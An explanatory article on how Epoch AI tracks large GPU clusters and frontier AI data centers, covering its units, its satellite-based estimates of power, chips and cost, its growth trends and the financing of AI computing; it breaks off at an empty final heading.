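# Epoch AI's tracking of large GPU clusters and frontier AI data centers

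## What does Epoch AI track, and how did its two databases develop?

Epoch AI is an independent nonprofit research institute, founded in 2021, that collects data on the development of artificial intelligence and uses it to make forecasts. It keeps public databases of AI models, chips, chip sales and AI companies, all free to reuse. Two of its databases cover the physical sites of AI computing. GPU Clusters, released in April 2025, lists large installations of AI chips described in press releases, news articles and research papers. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI computing; the American company Nvidia designs most of them.) The Frontier Data Centers Hub opened in November 2025 and is now called the AI data centers hub. It uses satellite images, permits and company documents.

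Most of Epoch AI's income comes from grants and donations. Its *Funders* page lists two grants from Coefficient Giving: $2.74 million in March 2026 for a "Public Data Center Tracker" and $22.7 million in October 2026 for general support. Epoch also earns money from companies whose sites it measures. Its clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, though they paid for other work, largely benchmarks and model evaluations. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Epoch does not lobby, and it considers editorial independence when choosing partners. The source list and calculation spreadsheet attached to every site in the hub are a more useful safeguard for readers, because anyone can use them to redo the calculations.

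### The units

Measures of computing capacity are based on floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions or multiplications a chip can do each second on numbers in a format that allows fractions. Calculations are faster but less precise when the chip uses fewer bits for each number. AI developers have moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and then 8-bit numbers as chips came to support them.

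To compare sites with different chips, Epoch converts everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100. The conversion in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

H100e = (number of chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The divisor is half of the 3.958 × 10^15 operations per second on Nvidia's data sheet, because the advertised figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that most AI work cannot use. H100e measures theoretical peak performance, so it is a better guide to training models than to running them for users. Nvidia's H20, for example, has about a seventh of the H100's computing power but runs models about as well on some tasks because its memory is fast.

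Electricity is a second measure of size. A site's power capacity, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), is the most it can draw at one moment. Its energy use is the power it actually draws, added up over time. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A site with 1,000 MW of capacity would use about 6.1 million megawatt-hours in a year at 70% of capacity, compared with 8.8 million at full capacity.

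IT power is the capacity available to the servers, network and storage. Total facility power also includes cooling, power conversion, lighting and other uses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is ordinarily the energy a whole facility used over some period divided by the energy its computers used; Google averaged 1.09 in 2025. Epoch's hub uses peak PUE, which is total facility power divided by IT power. Peak PUE tends to be a little higher because cooling must be sized for the hottest days. The hub's default is 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run very large cloud data centers) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is better evidence for a particular site.

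Which site is largest can depend on whether size is measured in megawatts or H100e. In late November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, had 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e, while OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100e. Abilene had more computing capacity despite having less power because it gets more computation out of each watt.

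### The GPU Clusters dataset

Before 2025, the obvious place to look up large computers was the Top500, a ranking published since 1993. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the GPU Clusters data, explains why the Top500 is a poor guide to AI computing. Entry is voluntary, and a cloud company has to take an expensive machine away from paying work to run the test. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022. The test, LINPACK, solves linear equations with 64-bit numbers, a precision that AI work does not need. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku score about the same on LINPACK, but Eagle, which has GPUs, is nearly seven times as fast at 8-bit precision.

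Commercial databases, such as the one from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, cover AI sites, but they require subscriptions, usually do not disclose their methods and sources, and focus on the current market. They are therefore of little use for studying a trend over six years.

Pilz and his co-authors James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim built a list from public material. They ran terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" through Google's search interface in consecutive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, with extra searches country by country. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o language model extracted each system's name and the number and type of its chips, which left about 2,500 candidates after the team removed duplicates. People then checked the candidates by hand. The team also drew on the Top500 (working out chip counts from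 the number of processor cores), Epoch's database of AI models, and searches by two Chinese-language analysts.

To be included, a system needed chips suited to AI work and at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it first ran. This threshold rises as hardware improves, since a machine that mattered in 2019 would be trivial in 2025. By March 2025, the leading system was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 chips of the H100 generation, and the threshold was 2,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) gives a fixed minimum of 1,000 H100s for systems from after 2024.

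Each entry describes a GPU cluster, meaning a set of such chips on one continuous campus. Pilz and colleagues also considered defining a cluster as the chips in a single building, the chips within a fixed radius, or any group of chips able to train a large model together. They rejected the radius because they did not know the exact location of most systems, and the last definition because public reports almost never describe the network between the chips. An upgrade that raises performance by more than 20%, or replaces most of the chips, gets a new entry.

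The resulting dataset contained 501 systems from 2019 to 2025 and 225 earlier ones. The ownership and country shares exclude planned systems, probable duplicates and doubtful reports, which left 470 systems.

Owners had reported a power figure for only 15% of the systems. For the others Epoch calculates one:

Power = chip TDP × number of chips × 1.82 × PUE

TDP, thermal design power, is the chip's rated maximum draw. The factor 1.82 comes from the specifications of an Nvidia H100 server and accounts for everything else in the server room, such as ordinary processors, network switches and storage. PUE here is an industry average for AI facilities, which falls from 1.31 in 2016 to 1.10 in 2025. For Colossus, 200,000 chips at 700 watts make 140 MW, and the two multipliers bring that to about 280 MW. The paper used 2.03 where the documentation now has 1.82, which gives about 313 MW, roughly a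 tenth more. Where reported figures existed, their correlation with the calculated ones was 0.97. This suggests that the relative sizes are about right, but a constant that was wrong by the same factor for every system would leave the correlation just as high.

Across the whole list, companies owned less than 40% of the recorded performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Clusters in the United States had about 75% of the total in March 2025, and those in China had about 15%. China's share had been near 40% at the start of 2022, though Pilz and colleagues could not tell whether that peak was real or came from gaps in the data.

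Pilz and colleagues estimated that the dataset covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in early 2025, and the share varied widely by company and type of chip. It included about 43% of Meta's chips, up to a quarter of Microsoft's, about 5% of Google's H100s and none of Apple's. (For Amazon's cloud division, the paper gives 10% in one place and 0% in another.) It included perhaps 20–37% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's own AI chips, the TPUs. These differences reflect companies' incentives to disclose. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and like to publicise successful projects, whereas Google used its TPUs in-house and gained little by describing them.

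Because the sample is incomplete, Pilz and colleagues did not try to infer shares for individual companies or chip types from it. They defended the shift towards private ownership because it is very large and appears throughout the data. Governments also publish more about their machines than companies do, so a complete list would probably put the companies' share above 80%.

The market research firm IDC's estimates of China's total 16-bit computing performance provide an outside check on the dataset's coverage by country. At the end of each year from 2020 to 2024, the dataset contained between 10% and 20% of IDC's figure. That is about the same fraction as for the world as a whole, so China does not seem to be underrepresented relative to the rest of the world.

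The check is rough, and the paper found no comparable total for any other country. If the dataset had covered 20% of American capacity and only 10% of Chinese capacity, the true ratio between the two would be 2.5 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. The United States would still lead, but the size of its lead is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The ratio also depends on the unit. Chinese systems came to about a fifth of the American total in 16-bit FLOP/s, but about an eighth in the paper's version of H100e, because that conversion counts no 8-bit speedup for chips that lack an 8-bit mode. "About three-quarters in the United States" is a fair summary of early 2025, but the data are too uncertain to support a more exact percentage.

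### From reports to satellite images

GPU Clusters is built from announcements, so it is limited to what owners chose to publish and when they chose to publish it, however thorough the search. For most entries, the start date is the date of the first report that the system existed. Some chip counts are based on phrases like Amazon's "more than 4,000" chips. More than a hundred entries were for planned systems.

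By late 2025, much of the news about data centers concerned plans. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave as one reason for a new database that very large sites open in stages, and companies do not always make clear which stage an announced figure refers to. For example, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to hold the equivalent of 5 million H100s when complete, but still listed its capacity as zero in April 2026.

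The hub therefore tracks construction. Staff look for cleared land, roofs, cooling equipment and backup generators in satellite images, compare what they see with permits and company statements, and then estimate power and computing capacity. Each site has a timeline of dated entries giving the state of the buildings, IT power, H100e and cost. When the hub had 96 sites, it had 576 entries. It listed a chip owner for 86 of the sites and a user for 71, each labeled "confident", "likely" or "speculative". Users are harder to identify because AI companies rent much of their capacity, often under secret contracts.

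Epoch also changed the unit of record. In the hub, an AI data center is one or more nearby buildings that run AI chips and share a chip owner or facility operator. Epoch sets no strict distance limit but uses a rule of thumb of under 10 km, and the buildings need not share a network. A hub entry can therefore cover a wider area than a GPU cluster, which must occupy one continuous campus, so the two databases cannot be added together or matched entry by entry.

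At launch on 4 November 2025, the hub covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with a total of about 2.5 million H100e. Epoch estimated that this was about 15% of the roughly 15 million H100e that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By 16 September 2026, the hub covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In November 2026, Epoch AI counted 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power. By late that month, the count was 99 sites, with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power. For comparison, New York City's electricity demand peaks at about 11 GW.

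Epoch AI last updated GPU Clusters, the older database, on 13 March 2026. It now labels the database deprecated and sends readers to the hub.

The latest estimate of coverage, for 3 December 2026, is 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The 13 sites added since September raised coverage by about two percentage points. Later additions tend to raise it less because Epoch started with some of the biggest sites and because the world total it measures them against keeps growing.

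That total is also an estimate. It comes from Epoch's Chip Sales database, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes as built from financial reports and analysts' estimates, since exact sales figures are often unavailable. Coverage is therefore one uncertain number divided by another, and the interval is wide enough that the hub could be missing anywhere from a fifth to more than two-thirds of the world's capacity. Rounding could easily explain the two-point difference between September and December, but not the rise from 15% to 46%.

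Some gaps in the hub's coverage are deliberate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the threshold as roughly 100 MW of IT power once a site is complete. With some exceptions, a site must have started operating in 2024 or later, which keeps the focus on buildings designed for AI. A planned site qualifies only if construction has begun and Epoch thinks it has a significant chance of completion, so the hub covers at most the next two to three years. Epoch accepts that the smaller sites it excludes could together hold a significant amount of computing.

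The other large gap is geographical. Texas alone had 15 of the 99 sites in late November 2026, and Ohio and Virginia had seven each. Epoch applies a lower size threshold abroad to compensate, and the hub now includes sites in Malaysia, Indonesia, Portugal and the United Arab Emirates, among other places. Still, Globaia's *The Build-out*, a web page that maps the hub's data, counted only three sites in China among the 86 in an earlier version. Globaia attributes this to the limits of open sources. The method works so well in the United States in large part because many local governments there put permits online; elsewhere the rules on publication vary widely.

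The hub has far better evidence on individual sites than the abandoned GPU Clusters dataset and covers much more of the world's capacity. But its country totals depend on where Epoch could look as well as where companies have built, so its three Chinese sites are a poor basis for calculating China's share of world computing. For that question, the older dataset, though thin, at least came with a check against an outside estimate.

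## How does Epoch estimate a data center's power, computing capacity and cost?

Epoch estimates a site's power first and works out most of the other figures from it. Owners rarely publish the number of chips in a building, but chips turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, and the cooling equipment that removes it is usually outdoors and visible in satellite images. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch, explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that cooling is a useful clue to power, which can then be related to computing and cost.

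Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the GPU Clusters paper, argued in late 2024 that the number, type and power use of chips are all hard to extract from satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. They were right about the chips, which Epoch has to identify by other means.

### Finding a site and dating its buildings

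Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, was easy to find because it was already in the GPU Clusters dataset. Epoch learns of other sites from company announcements, news stories, social media and commercial databases. It also finds some by accident, as when it came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's. When staff read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county until they found freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they knew in Indiana.

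A data center can look like a warehouse or a factory from above, so Epoch looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a nearby electrical substation. US substations are usually open grey slabs covered in equipment, while those in China are often indoors. The Federation of American Scientists, whose author helped annotate images for the hub, adds that generators, unlike cooling units, have no visible fans, and that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

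Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten metres, which is enough to show when land clearing starts and when roofs go on. Epoch needs a resolution of 30 cm or finer to count the fans on a cooling unit, and it usually has to buy those images. A recent image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, so Epoch has only a handful for most sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists five, and staff fill the gaps between them with other evidence.

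Land clearing at Abilene began around 31 May 2024. By late June 2025, Building 1 had its chillers, and OpenAI said Oracle had started delivering racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips that month. Crusoe, the developer, announced on 30 September that the first phase (Buildings 1 and 2) was live. But a satellite image from 26 September showed many neatly parked cars at Building 1 and construction equipment still at Building 2. Epoch therefore counted only one building, with 103 MW of IT power, and added the second on 24 December, the completion date in a Texas regulatory filing. Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished in March 2026, but fewer cars were parked outside them, and in late April Oracle was still describing 200 MW as operational. Epoch dated their start to 23 May.

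In September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, but it gave no date for the other two. Epoch estimated a date by comparing Building 8 with Building 3. Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, and Building 3 had taken about seven more months, so Building 8 should have started in early November. A quarter of the 824 MW that Epoch listed for Abilene in November depends on this comparison. Epoch assumed in the comparison that Building 3 started in April, but its own timeline gives late May. With that date, Building 8 would have started in late November.

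Other sites show more direct signs of activity. In January 2026, water vapour was rising from five of the seven cooling towers at each of two Google buildings in Iowa, and Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* infers from this that the buildings were running close to full capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* judges activity at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia partly from the coloured smears that turning fan blades leave in a satellite image.

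Permits also provide information about what a company plans to build. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. It may also include the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings. The application for Abilene's first two buildings contains blueprints. Companies often install enough backup capacity to carry a site's peak load, so the generators' total capacity is a rough measure of the site's power. Sometimes companies install much less, which is increasingly common at the largest AI sites, and an estimate based on the generators is then too low.

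Permits can also go out of date. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. By May 2026, the company had regraded the land for a new nine-building design, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. The layout and schedule in the original plans were therefore no longer correct.

### From cooling equipment to power

Epoch built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas convert the result into power:

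IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead, which lies between 1 and the peak PUE, accounts for the heat that power supplies and lighting give off in addition to the heat from the computers. Epoch does not always use its default peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4. For example, the developer Vantage reports 1.4 GW of IT power for a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts total facility power at about 2 GW because summers there are hot and the closed-loop cooling uses more energy than evaporation would.

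A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the first part of the model. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model predicts a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

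144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two figures agree to within 1%, but this confirms only the step from fans to cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW per building, which cannot come from putting the 210.5 MW straight into the formula. Dividing 210.5 MW by an overhead between 1 and 1.2 would give at least 175 MW of IT power. Google may have installed far more cooling than its computers need.

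Product specifications suggest that a unit's true cooling capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half the model's prediction, because it depends on operating conditions such as fan speed, which an image does not show. Epoch has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value.

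These results make the model look somewhat better than it is, because the largest error was originally bigger and Epoch then tuned the model using the same reference data. Epoch's broader estimate, that 80% of its IT power figures will be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, is a safer guide. For a site listed at 100 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between about 71 and 140 MW. The Federation of American Scientists gives a wider range for xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where Epoch's cooling calculations ran from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with an announced capacity of 300 MW.

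Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch first analysed the Fairwater site, staff mistook the large fans of air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the cooling model estimated 1.5 GW. That figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, which exposed the mistake, but a similar error that produced a believable number would be harder to catch. Epoch now lists 369 MW of IT power for the building, about a quarter of the original estimate, and does not name the cooling model among its sources for the site.

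Epoch's cooling model does not currently cover some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centers, because they have no obvious external fans to measure. One of these Amazon data centers can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

Thermal cameras do not always solve the problem. SynMax, which sells satellite and drone monitoring, flew a thermal drone over Fairwater in August 2026. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) reports warm cooling equipment beside one hall but no strong signal from the neighbouring hall, which has cooling units mounted on its sides. SynMax also lists the two halls at a combined 114 MW, less than a third of Epoch's figure for the first building, but the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

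### From power to chips, and back

If Epoch knows how many chips a site has, it can calculate power without counting fans:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip includes a share of the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each server. The factor of 1.14 accounts for equipment outside the servers, such as the switches that connect them. Epoch based the factor on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for its GB200 systems. Epoch trusts this calculation more than the cooling model but rarely has the data it requires.

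It does have them for Colossus 2, a Memphis site built by xAI, now listed under SpaceXAI, that became the subject of a public dispute over its capacity. In an S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, SpaceX described the site's first cluster as having about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets "compute power" as the power of the servers alone. Each chip can perform about 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, or 2.53 times as many as an H100. The cluster's figures are therefore:

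210 MW × 1.14 ≈ 239 MW of IT power

110,000 chips × 2.53 ≈ 278,000 H100e

0.239 GW × $38 billion per GW ≈ $9.1 billion

The first line depends on Epoch's interpretation. If SpaceX meant all the computing equipment, the site had 210 MW of IT power and Epoch's figure is 14% too high. "GB200" is also ambiguous, because Nvidia uses the name for a module containing two GPUs, while Epoch takes such counts to mean single GPUs. Dividing 210 MW among 110,000 chips gives 1.9 kW each, which supports Epoch's reading here because it is close to the roughly 1.8 kW implied by its figures for Abilene. The cooling equipment is also roughly consistent, since Epoch counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2 in September 2025 and estimated that they could support 200 MW.

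For most sites the calculation runs the other way, from power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated maximum for the chip alone. Epoch AI calculates a server overhead of 1.53 for Nvidia's GB200 systems and multiplies it by the IT overhead of 1.14 to get 1.74. It uses the same 1.74 for servers with other companies' chips, so its estimate of the number of Google chips at a site depends partly on the overhead of an Nvidia server.

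The formula also requires a chip type, which owners often do not disclose. Epoch infers the type from a separate dataset on which companies own which chips, assuming that chips enter service about three months after their sale. For example, Epoch would assume that a Google site that opened in early 2026 uses a mix of two generations of the company's own chips, TPU v6e and TPU v7. It would assume that a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s.

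Details of a building can help Epoch AI identify its chips. At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 had the same design as the earlier ones but slightly larger chillers. This suggested the same number of servers drawing a little more power, which fits Nvidia's newer B300 chip. Mistaking B200s for B300s would barely change the computing estimate, because Epoch credits both chips with the same 8-bit performance. For a future building at Huawei's Inner Mongolia campus, Epoch multiplies a reported capacity of 100,000 chips by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district.

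The computing estimate can be less stable than the power estimate because it depends on chip types. An earlier version of the hub listed Google's Omaha site at 108,000 H100e and 158 MW of IT power for May 2026. By September 2026, Epoch had cut the computing estimate for that date by almost a fifth, to 88,000 H100e, but left the power estimate unchanged.

Using one Epoch dataset to fill gaps in another risks circular reasoning. The ownership dataset's figures for xAI come from Epoch's analysis of xAI's data centers, and its figures for Amazon come partly from similar analysis. If Epoch used those figures to infer the chips at the same companies' sites, it would be treating its own estimates as independent evidence. Epoch therefore uses only the parts of the ownership data that do not depend on the hub. It also labels each chip type and quantity in the hub's records as either a company disclosure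 or an estimate.

### The cost model

Epoch estimates a data center's cost by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt. This includes $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and electrical works. For the first cluster at Colossus 2, that comes to about $6.2 billion for servers and networking and $2.9 billion for the rest. Per gigawatt of total facility power, the cost is typically about $30 billion.

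When the hub opened in November 2025, Epoch AI estimated the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The current figure is lower almost entirely because it is per gigawatt of power for all IT equipment, not only servers. Dividing the earlier figure by 1.14 to include the other equipment gives $38.6 billion.

Epoch AI has published a cost breakdown for a typical 1 GW site owned by an American hyperscaler. It combines SemiAnalysis's estimates of GB200 server prices with a construction cost index, a guide to substation costs, and land prices. The ratio of land to power comes from 18 large sites that reported both. The breakdown assumes that all electricity comes from the grid, which is not the case at sites such as Colossus 2, which has its own gas turbines. Epoch notes that on-site generation would probably raise the cost of the facility.

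Epoch estimates each site's cost by multiplying its power by a single rate, because the cost of AI chips per watt has changed little over time. It therefore estimates about $38 billion per gigawatt for both Google's Omaha site, which is full of chips that Google designs for itself, and Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Real costs vary with the hardware, the buyer's negotiated discount, local wages and tax breaks. Any error in the power estimate also causes a proportional error in the cost estimate. The cost estimate represents the capital needed to bring a site into operation, which can differ greatly from what the owner has paid by that date, since repaying loans may take many years.

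### Comparing several estimates

Epoch guards against errors mainly by estimating the same quantity in several ways. For Abilene, it has six estimates of total facility power, some from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch judged 147 MW the most trustworthy and consistent. The highest estimate is 29% above that.

The site's published figures are close to that value. Each building has 103 MW of IT power, and multiplying by the default peak PUE of 1.4 gives 144 MW. In September 2026 Oracle said that the six buildings it had delivered represented 618 MW, or 103 MW each. Crusoe had earlier reported the same figure per building. Their agreement is good evidence of the buildings' intended capacity, but the two companies are partners in the project, so their figures are not independent measurements.

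Epoch AI's estimates for the first Colossus site can be compared with a customer's figures. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had disclosed that the site held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s. An H200 has the same 8-bit performance as an H100, and a B200 counts as 2.53 H100s, so the total is 200,000 + 30,000 × 2.53, or about 276,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts IT power at 340 MW. When Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site, it announced more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Both figures are consistent with Epoch's, but they are only minimums, so they would also fit somewhat larger or smaller estimates.

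## What do the data imply for the growth of AI computing, and how have the forecasts fared?

The first growth estimates came from the GPU Clusters data. Pilz and colleagues kept 389 systems that they were confident had operated between January 2019 and March 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit precision when the systems first ran. Performance grew 2.5× a year (90% confidence interval 2.4–2.7×), doubling about every nine months. The number of chips per system and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6× a year. Power grew 2.0× a year, and the cost of hardware grew 1.9×.

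AI chips in general improved more slowly, by about 1.4× a year at 16-bit precision. Pilz and colleagues think the leading systems did better because their owners bought the newest chips. Company-owned systems also grew faster than public ones, at 2.7× a year compared with 1.9×.

The paper extended these trends to June 2030. Compounding from Colossus in March 2025 for five and a quarter years roughly reproduces the results:

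Chips: 200,000 × 1.6^5.25 ≈ 2.4 million

Hardware cost: $7 billion × 1.9^5.25 ≈ $200 billion

Power: 300 MW × 2.0^5.25 ≈ 11 GW

The paper's own figures are two million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW. Most of the gap in power comes from rounding. The paper also gives a doubling time for power of 13 months, or about 1.9× a year, which yields 8.6 GW.

Pilz and colleagues thought the industry could probably get enough chips and money, given the past growth of chip production and commitments such as the $500 billion Stargate project. They thought enough power would be harder to get, because 9 GW is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and no existing industrial site uses that much. They expected companies to split a training run across several locations, so that no one place would have to supply all the electricity.

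### The single-site record since 2024

The hub allows a more direct measurement, because it dates each stage of construction. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September, Epoch AI found that the record for IT power had doubled every ten months. A doubling time converts to yearly growth as follows:

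Yearly growth = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

Computing: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3×

Power: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3×

Computing per watt: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4×

The last figure is close to the 1.34× a year that Pilz and colleagues found for energy efficiency. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch derives most sites' computing capacity from their power, so the ratio of the two partly reflects Epoch's assumptions about chips.

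Both trends rest on very few sites. The computing trend uses ten observations and the power trend six, and two of those six are Amazon's New Carlisle site surpassing its own earlier capacity. Epoch tested the effect of measurement error by randomly changing the sites' sizes and dates and refitting the trends. The middle 90% of results ran from 2.3× to 5.1× a year for computing and from 1.5× to 2.9× for power.

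Later revisions also change which sites set records. In the June analysis, Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio set the computing record twice, with about 490,000 H100e in February 2026 and 760,000 in May. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated in October, gives the site 419,000 H100e throughout those months, too few to have set a record. The trend would probably change little, since New Carlisle's figure for March 2026 lies close to the same line.

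The figure of 2.5× a year covers the ten leading systems over six years at 16-bit precision, while 3.3× a year covers only the largest site over less than two years at 8-bit precision. The higher figure therefore does not by itself show that growth has accelerated.

### Growth of the world total

Epoch estimates world computing capacity from chip sales, independently of the hub. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of that work, gives the rate as 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7–4.1×. This rate matches the growth of the single-site record only by coincidence. At the end of March 2026, the largest site had about 690,000 H100e, or roughly 3% of the 20.2 million sold worldwide through 2025.

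In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The January figure instead describes the total computing power accumulated.

The difference in definition does not fully explain the difference in rates. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total eventually grows at the same rate. The January estimate also covered the 2023 surge in sales, after which growth slowed. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the past year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6×, which fits the slower rate.

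### From a site to a training run

When the hub opened in November 2025, Epoch AI wrote that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100e if past trends held. The hub's construction timelines help show whether any one site could host such a run. In the June 2026 projections, Google's Goodnight site in Texas would reach 2.0 million H100e in October 2027, and the developer QTS's site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would reach 3.5 million a month later.

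A run of that size would need more computing than OpenAI had in total when Epoch AI last assessed it in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That article estimates the total at about 1.7 million H100e, based on the power capacity OpenAI had disclosed for all its data centers.

The amount of computation in a training run also depends on facts that satellite images cannot show:

Total operations = H100e × 1.979 × 10^15 × share of site × utilisation × seconds

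Utilisation here means the fraction of the chips' theoretical peak speed that a run achieves, not the fraction of electrical capacity that a site draws. Stargate Abilene, with an estimated 1,019,000 H100e in November 2026, shows how much the assumptions matter. If OpenAI used the whole site for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run would total about 6.3 × 10^27 operations. With half the site for 60 days at 30% utilisation, it would total about 1.6 × 10^27, a quarter as much. Using 16-bit numbers would roughly halve the peak speed, and therefore both totals.

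The share of the site used for a training run is particularly hard to guess, because the same chips can train models, run experiments and serve users, and a company can change the mix from week to week. A site's capacity also doesn't strictly limit the size of a run, because developers can link several campuses. Epoch AI notes that they have done this, though so far only at smaller scales than the largest runs. If the practice spreads, as Pilz and colleagues expected, the single-site record will become a poorer guide to the size of the largest run.

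### Energy and financing

Energy forecasts have to scale capacity down to average use, which Epoch AI puts at 60–80% of capacity. At that rate, the hub's 99 sites, with 20.4 GW of facility power in late November 2026, would consume about 107 to 143 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) a year, against 179 TWh at full use. Capacity is still the right figure for sizing a site's grid connection, which has to carry the peak load.

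The single-site record is also a poor measure of growth in total electricity demand, because companies can add a great deal of capacity at medium-sized sites without breaking it.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic financed a large expansion. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch traced nearly $50 billion of debt to two sets of deals.

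In the first, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The chip designer Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The remaining $4.5 billion had no such support and carried an interest rate of 8.5%, compared with 5.75% for most of the supported debt, partly because its holders would also be repaid last.

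In the second set of deals, developers borrowed $15.2 billion to build five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings for Anthropic's use, and Google has promised to cover some of the rent if Fluidstack defaults.

The amounts also provide a rough check on Epoch's cost model. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 1.43 GW would cost about $54 billion, compared with $49.7 billion of debt. The figures agree only loosely, since developers normally put in some of their own money and the chip order may not match the buildings exactly. Epoch's hub lists two of the five sites, Lake Mariner in New York and Barber Lake in Texas, at the same capacities as the loan documents, and Epoch expects both to be complete by the end of April 2027.

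Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The case is good evidence that investors would lend about $50 billion for a fast-growing AI company when richer suppliers shared the risk, but weaker evidence that they would lend much more. Broadcom and its partners want to support more than 20 GW of such deployments through 2028, and at Epoch's rate per gigawatt, the servers and networking alone would cost over $500 billion. The largest cloud companies also have less spare cash than before. In June 2026, Epoch projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year.

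### The November 2025 forecasts

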